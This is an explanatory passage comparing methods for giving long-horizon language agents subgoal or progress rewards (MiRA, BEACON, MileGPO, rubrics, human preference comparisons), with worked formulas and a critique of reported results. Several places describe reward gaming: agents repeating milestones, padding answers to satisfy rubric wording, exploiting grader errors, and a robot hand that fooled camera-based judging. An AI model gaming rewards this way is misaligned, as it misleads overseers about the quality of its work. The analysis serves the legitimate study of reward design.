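A designer can avoid writing every subgoal herself by taking them from a language model, from events in the environment or from attempts that succeeded. She can also do without a list of subgoals and have a model or a person judge the agent's work. With any of these, some person or program still has to choose what counts as progress and detect it:

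| Source | Who chooses | Who detects | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The model, following a prompt and examples | A model that reads the attempt | Good routes skip a subgoal, or the model accepts unfinished work |
| Environment | The designer, who picks the events that count | Code | The events don't lead to the goal |
| Successful attempts | A scoring formula | Code that matches states | The formula picks common states instead of useful ones |
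| Rubric | Whoever writes the criteria | A model | The agent meets the wording but not its purpose |
| Human comparisons | Nobody writes a list | People, then a model of their choices | The agent learns to look good |

### Asking a language model

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes MiRA, a method from Google DeepMind. The researchers used it to train Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, to carry out tasks on websites. They tested the model on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated sites, including an online shop, a forum, a map and the code-sharing site GitLab.

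A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides each task into exactly four subgoals, using the task's instruction and a screenshot of the first page. For a customer's question about their latest order, the subgoals are to go to the account page, open the order history, find the most recent order, and read its status and arrival date. The researchers supplied two worked examples for each kind of website and revised the prompt until the subgoals predicted success well.

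Four subgoals don't suit every task. For a request to like all of one user's posts in a forum, the third subgoal is to like the first post, and the fourth is to repeat this for all other visible posts. The fourth subgoal could take two clicks or two hundred. An agent could also complete that subgoal by liking only the posts on the screen, without finishing the task.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the detector, reading the record of an attempt and marking which subgoals the agent has reached at each step. The researchers tested these marks by comparing them with the final results. Of the attempts that reached all four subgoals, 79% completed the task. But only 60% of the successful attempts reached all four, partly because the agent sometimes found a valid route that skipped one.

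The number of completed subgoals predicted success better than whether all four were complete. If you pick one successful and one failed attempt at random, the successful one has the higher count about 84% of the time, with ties counted as half. These attempts came from an agent trained with MiRA, so the subgoals may predict success less well for other agents.

MiRA turns the marks into a progress score between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent reaches its four subgoals at steps 3, 5, 9 and 12, and finishes at step 14. Its score is 0.25 at step 3, 0.5 at step 5 and 0.75 at step 9. The score rises linearly between these steps, so it is 0.625 at step 7. The last quarter is spread over steps 9 to 14 so that the score keeps rising until the agent finishes.

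A neural network, P, learns to predict this score from the agent's past actions and the current page. The reward for a step from s to s' is then

r' = r + α [P(s') − P(s)]

where r is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.3. A step that raises progress from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore earns 0.075. (The formula leaves out the discount factor, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't strictly apply.) After each round of attempts, the researchers train P and the agent on the results, then choose more tasks similar to the ones the agent failed.

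Gemma 3's success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%, but much of the rise came before MiRA's reinforcement learning began:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 6.4% |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then WebRL, an earlier method | 35.1% |
| Imitation, then MiRA without the progress network | About 35% |
| Imitation, then full MiRA | 43.0% |

Imitation accounts for 24.5 of the 36.6 points gained, reinforcement learning without milestones for about 4, and the milestones for about 8. Those 8 points are about 13 of the 165 tasks. MiRA is more fairly compared with the 35.1% that WebRL reached with Gemma 3. The paper's abstract instead compares it with WebRL's 38.4%, which came from an agent with a different base model, Llama 3.1.

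The split is only approximate because the parts of MiRA depend on each other. When the researchers kept the milestones but used a simpler estimate of how much each action had helped, the agent's success rate was just over 37%. With a different rule for updating the policy, it was about 33%. The benefit also varied between websites. With the same base model, MiRA succeeded on 56.7% of GitLab tasks, compared with 43.3% for WebRL, but both succeeded on 30.8% of tasks on the map site.

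A person still had to set α, the weight on progress. In a separate test on what the paper calls validation tasks, success was 30.9% with α at 0, 36.4% at 0.3, and 25.5% at 0.8, so too much weight on progress was worse than none. All five percentages the paper reports for this test correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 165, which is the size of the main test. The researchers may therefore have tuned α on the same tasks they used for the final result.

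MiRA reduced the share of attempts in which the agent got stuck midway from about 33% after imitation to about 21%, but the share in which it stopped with a wrong result rose to about 31%. Wang, Gooding and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the large reward for successful endings, which taught all the trained agents to stop even when unsure. They also attribute it to the judge of final success, a separate model that tended to check whether the agent had reached the right page and often missed errors in its answer.

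MiRA also does little for an agent that can't reach the first subgoal, because the progress reward then stays near zero. In these experiments, the agent could already start most tasks after imitation training.

### Choosing events in the environment

In many environments, a program can detect events that show progress, without using a second model. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, use these events in a method called BEACON. They tested it in three text environments, where agents do household tasks (ALFWorld), buy products from a simulated shop (WebShop), and carry out virtual experiments (ScienceWorld).

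BEACON builds on GRPO, a common training method for language models. GRPO runs a group of attempts at the same task and gives every action in an attempt the same credit,

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two of eight attempts succeed, each action in those two gets a credit of 1.73, and each action in the other six gets −0.58. An agent that correctly picks up an apple but then fails to heat it is penalized for picking it up. In ALFWorld, at the worst point in training, over 40% of the actions that recurred in the same state got positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another.

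BEACON divides each attempt at its milestones, such as picking up the apple. If the agent reaches milestone k at step t_k, each earlier step t in that segment gets

r_t = R_ms × 0.95^(t_k − t)

where R_ms is the milestone reward. Steps after the last milestone get nothing. From each r_t, BEACON subtracts the average reward per step in the same segment, taken over all attempts that got that far. It then adds the result to the GRPO credit for the whole attempt.

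Suppose R_ms is 10, and two attempts reach the first milestone, one at step 5 and the other at step 10. Their average rewards per step are 9.05 and 8.03, so the number to subtract is 8.54. The faster attempt gets the following credit for its first segment:

| Step | Reward | Segment credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.15 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 8.57 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 9.03 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 9.50 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 1.46 |

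If this attempt later fails, and two of the eight attempts succeed, GRPO alone would give step 5 a credit of −0.58, while BEACON gives it 1.46 − 0.58 = 0.88. Early steps get less credit, and step 1 still has negative credit even if it was necessary. The slower attempt has a lower total, with −2.23 for its first step, so BEACON also favours shorter routes to the milestone.

The table shows success rates with a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. GiGPO is another method that gives credit to individual steps, by comparing actions taken in the same state:

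| Test | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, all tasks | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% |
| ALFWorld, long tasks | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% |
| WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 75.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 21.1% | 25.8% | 45.3% |

BEACON also came first in all three environments with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model. The gain on long tasks is the paper's most striking result, but the evidence for it is narrow, because the figures for long tasks are identical to those for a single type of task, picking up two objects. The researchers used one random seed for training and tested each agent on 128 samples, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

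The comparison also favors BEACON because GRPO and GiGPO don't get the milestones. In ScienceWorld, where BEACON's lead is largest, the environment itself reports when the agent reaches a subgoal. A fairer test of the credit formula would give GRPO and GiGPO a reward at the same subgoals.

Some of the paper's ablations show how much the choice of milestones matters:

| Version of BEACON | ALFWorld | WebShop |
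|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Half of the milestones missing | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Milestones at random steps | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| No credit for the whole attempt | 23.4% | 67.9% |

Randomly placed milestones were barely better than GRPO, so dividing an attempt into segments helps little unless the segments end at useful events. Omitting half of the milestones lowered performance much less than placing them randomly, which suggests that a designer can leave some out. In ALFWorld, removing the credit for the whole attempt gave the worst result. Wang, Yan and colleagues explain that credit within segments can encourage actions that reach a milestone but later make the agent fail. In WebShop, reaching the milestones usually meant buying the right product, so the credit for the whole attempt mattered less.

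The researchers decided that picking up or heating an object counts as a subgoal in ALFWorld, and that certain page changes count in WebShop, then wrote code to recognise these events. The paper claims that this detector needs no manual annotation, which is true in the sense that nobody labels the individual attempts. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that designing such detectors takes domain knowledge and may not work where subgoals are unclear.

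A designer makes these same decisions for hand-written subgoals, but here she makes them once per environment instead of once per task. This is much less work in ALFWorld, which has over 3,000 training tasks of only six types. If the detector counts every pickup, however, an agent could create new milestones by picking up the same apple repeatedly. BEACON also matches milestones by number, so if one agent cleans an apple first and another finds the plate first, it compares two different segments as though they were the same.

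### Learning from successful attempts

With enough attempts at a task, a program can look for states that the successful ones share. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this without a hand-written list of events or a second model. It runs eight attempts at each task and merges them into one graph, in which identical observations become a single point and each action is an arrow to the next point.

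The method extends GraphGPO, which gives an action more credit the closer it brings the agent to a successful final state. With the settings in the paper, an action that leads to that state gets a credit of 10, one that ends a step away gets 2, and one that ends two steps away gets 0.4. This rule gave equal credit to both actions in 72.7% of pairs from the same state in WebShop, and in 54.4% of such pairs in ALFWorld.

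To separate them, MileGPO gives each state v that appears in a successful attempt the score

S(v) = max(p(v) − p, 0) + m(v) + 0.25 × C(v)

Here p is the success rate of the whole group, and p(v) is the success rate of the attempts that visited v. The second term, m(v), is the fraction of successful attempts that visited v. The last term, C(v), is between 0 and 1 and measures how many arrows meet at v.

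Suppose four of eight attempts succeed. Leaving out the small last term, three states could score as follows:

| State | Attempts that visit it | Successes among them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting square | 8 | 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Agent has the key | 5 | 4 | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 |
| A corner on one winning route | 1 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 |

Having the key scores highest, as it should. But the starting square scores higher than the corner, although reaching the starting square achieves nothing. A state can therefore look like a milestone just because every attempt passes through it.

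MileGPO has two ways to reduce this problem. One gives more weight to milestones with higher scores. The other checks whether the actions that lead to a milestone bring the agent closer to the goal and succeed more often than the alternatives from the same state. It also looks for traps, which are states that appear only in failed attempts and that agents either reach in several attempts or keep returning to. An action gets less credit if it moves the agent towards a trap.

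The ablations show that finding milestones was not enough to improve on GraphGPO:

| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, no milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones with equal weights | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Milestones weighted by score | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% |

With equal weights, the milestones gave slightly worse results than no milestones. This is modest evidence of harm, since each method had only one training run and the difference in WebShop is small compared with the variation between tests, but it fits the example of the starting square. The full method did better in both environments. In WebShop, it beat Qian and colleagues' own reproduction of GraphGPO but did not beat the 78.65% that the GraphGPO paper reported.

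MileGPO rewards a move towards a milestone but doesn't penalize a move away from it, so an agent can get credit for returning to a milestone it has just left. The researchers acknowledge that this rule is not potential-based. The credit for the whole attempt should limit this problem, since an attempt that only moves back and forth will fail.

The method also needs at least one success in each group before it can find any milestones. In the earlier five-stage task, the first success takes 100,000 episodes on average, and milestones learned from successes can't guide the agent until then. After that, they can be used to identify which actions mattered. BEACON can reward the first stage from the start because the designer has already chosen it as a subgoal.

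### Learning from demonstrations

When the agent has not yet solved the task, human demonstrations can provide examples of success. If ten people solve the key-door-exit grid, all ten recordings include picking up the key and opening the door, so a program could propose those two events as subgoals.

The program can't identify which shared events were necessary from successes alone. If every recording succeeds, p(v) and p are both 1, so the first term in MileGPO's score is zero for every state. The rest of the score mostly measures how common the state is. If all ten people happened to walk along the left wall, the squares beside it would score as high on that measure as picking up the key. Failed attempts help because some of them will include the wall but not the key. Recordings from different layouts also help, since the wall may no longer be on the way.

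Wang, Gooding and colleagues observed that language-model agents also tend to repeat a core series of actions across successful attempts at the same web task, such as opening a menu, finding a project and clicking the button to copy it. Their progress network learns from this regularity. But if every successful attempt uses the menu, the network has no successful examples of an agent going directly to the right page.

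A designer could also skip the subgoals and train the agent to imitate the demonstrations. Wang, Yan and colleagues tried this in ALFWorld with model solutions and reached a 43% success rate, compared with 91.4% for BEACON. Imitation worked better in MiRA, where it produced most of the improvement, but there too the agent did better after practising with rewards.

### Scoring the work with a rubric

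A rubric is a written list of criteria for good work. Unlike most subgoals, the criteria usually apply to the finished result, so the agent can meet them in any order. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward can be a weighted average:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_n c_n) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n)

where c_i is 1 if the work meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the weight of that criterion.

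*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) applied this approach to questions in medicine and science, where a good answer can take many forms. A language model wrote a rubric for each question, using a reference answer as a guide, and another model graded the agent's answers. The researchers compared the weighted average with a single overall score from a grader given the whole rubric. The overall score generally worked better, possibly because a grader can account for how the criteria affect each other.

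Rubrics make some subgoals much easier to detect. For example, it is hard to write code that checks whether a house matches the style of its village. A model that can interpret images can at least try to judge this, so the designer doesn't need to list every matching style.

The designer still has to weigh the criteria. Suppose a rubric for the village house gives 1 point for an enclosed space, 2 for suitable materials, 2 for a good location and 3 for leaving the village undamaged. A house that meets the first three criteria but destroys the neighbour's house scores 5/8, or 0.63. That beats a plain but harmless shelter that meets only the first and last criteria, which scores 4/8, or 0.5. The designer could prevent this by giving any house that damages the village a reward of zero, but she would then have to decide which criteria deserve such a rule.

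A rubric can also reward wording instead of quality. If one criterion is that a medical answer tells the patient when to see a doctor, an agent can meet it by adding the same sentence to every answer. A rubric written for each question makes this harder because the advice has to fit the patient's symptoms, but the grader must then notice whether it does.

Even a fairly accurate grader can teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose it wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers, and the agent produces 128 bad answers in a round of training. Two or three of them will probably be rewarded. If they share a feature that misled the grader, training makes that feature more common, and the grader's error rate rises above 2%. Testing the grader on ordinary answers before training would not reveal this.

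Two experiments from 2026 showed signs of this problem. In the video-editing experiment, the judge's scores for individual turns kept rising while the finished edits got worse. In MiRA, the judge often accepted the right page even when the answer was wrong. Neither experiment used a full rubric for finished work, but rubrics have the same weakness because they also depend on a model to apply written criteria.

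### Asking people which result is better

People can often recognise good work without being able to list what makes it good. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this ability to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip, since it would be hard for a designer to specify the right angle and speed at every moment of the jump.

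A neural network learned a reward function from these choices. If it gives clip A a total reward of R(A) and clip B a total of R(B), the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

For example, if the learned reward gives clip A a total R(A) of 3 and clip B a total R(B) of 2, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is about 0.73. If the person chooses B, training lowers R(A) and raises R(B). Meanwhile, the robot practises with the learned reward, which produces new clips for the person to compare. The robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

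The network could learn from comparisons that a clip with half a turn was better than one with none, even before the robot had completed a flip, so nobody had to reward crouching, jumping and turning separately. Comparisons can therefore provide some of the same early guidance as subgoals, as long as some of the agent's failures are better than others.

The comparisons have to continue during training. When the researchers collected all of them at the start, the agent could later reach situations that the reward network had not been trained to evaluate. In Pong, for example, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

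The time people spend judging depends on the length of the clips. The backflip clips lasted only a second or two, but if each comparison required two ten-minute videos of an agent building a house, 900 comparisons would take 300 hours. Short excerpts would be quicker to watch, but a person who sees only ten seconds of wall-building can't judge the finished house. People also can judge only what they can see, as the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera showed.

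### Where the work goes

Automation most clearly saves time in writing subgoals for individual tasks. MiRA's training pool had 1,573 tasks, so writing four subgoals for each would mean 6,292 subgoals, or about 105 hours of work at one minute per subgoal. Gemini needs only a prompt and a few examples. People still selected the tasks, and someone has to check at least a sample of the subgoals. Even when a subgoal is clearly sensible, the checker may not notice that a good route would skip it.

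MileGPO replaces the list of events with a formula, but the paper lists more than 25 numbers for researchers to set, four of which differ between ALFWorld and WebShop. The hand-written reward for opening a cabinet door has a similar number of settings. MileGPO uses the same numbers for thousands of tasks, however, so the work per task is far smaller.

MiRA, BEACON and MileGPO all keep a separate signal for final success, and BEACON did very badly in ALFWorld without it. These methods therefore speed up learning when somebody can already tell whether the agent has completed the task. They don't help a designer who can't define an attractive house, because there would be no reliable successes to learn from or to test the subgoals against.

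Rubrics and human comparisons can provide that missing signal, but most of the remaining work goes into the judge. The designer has to test whether it agrees with people she trusts, and repeat the test as the agent improves, because a trained agent will produce work the judge has never seen. If she uses a model as the judge, she also needs some people to look at the finished work without seeing the model's score. Otherwise she can't tell whether a rising score means the agent is building better houses or has found another mistake in the judge.
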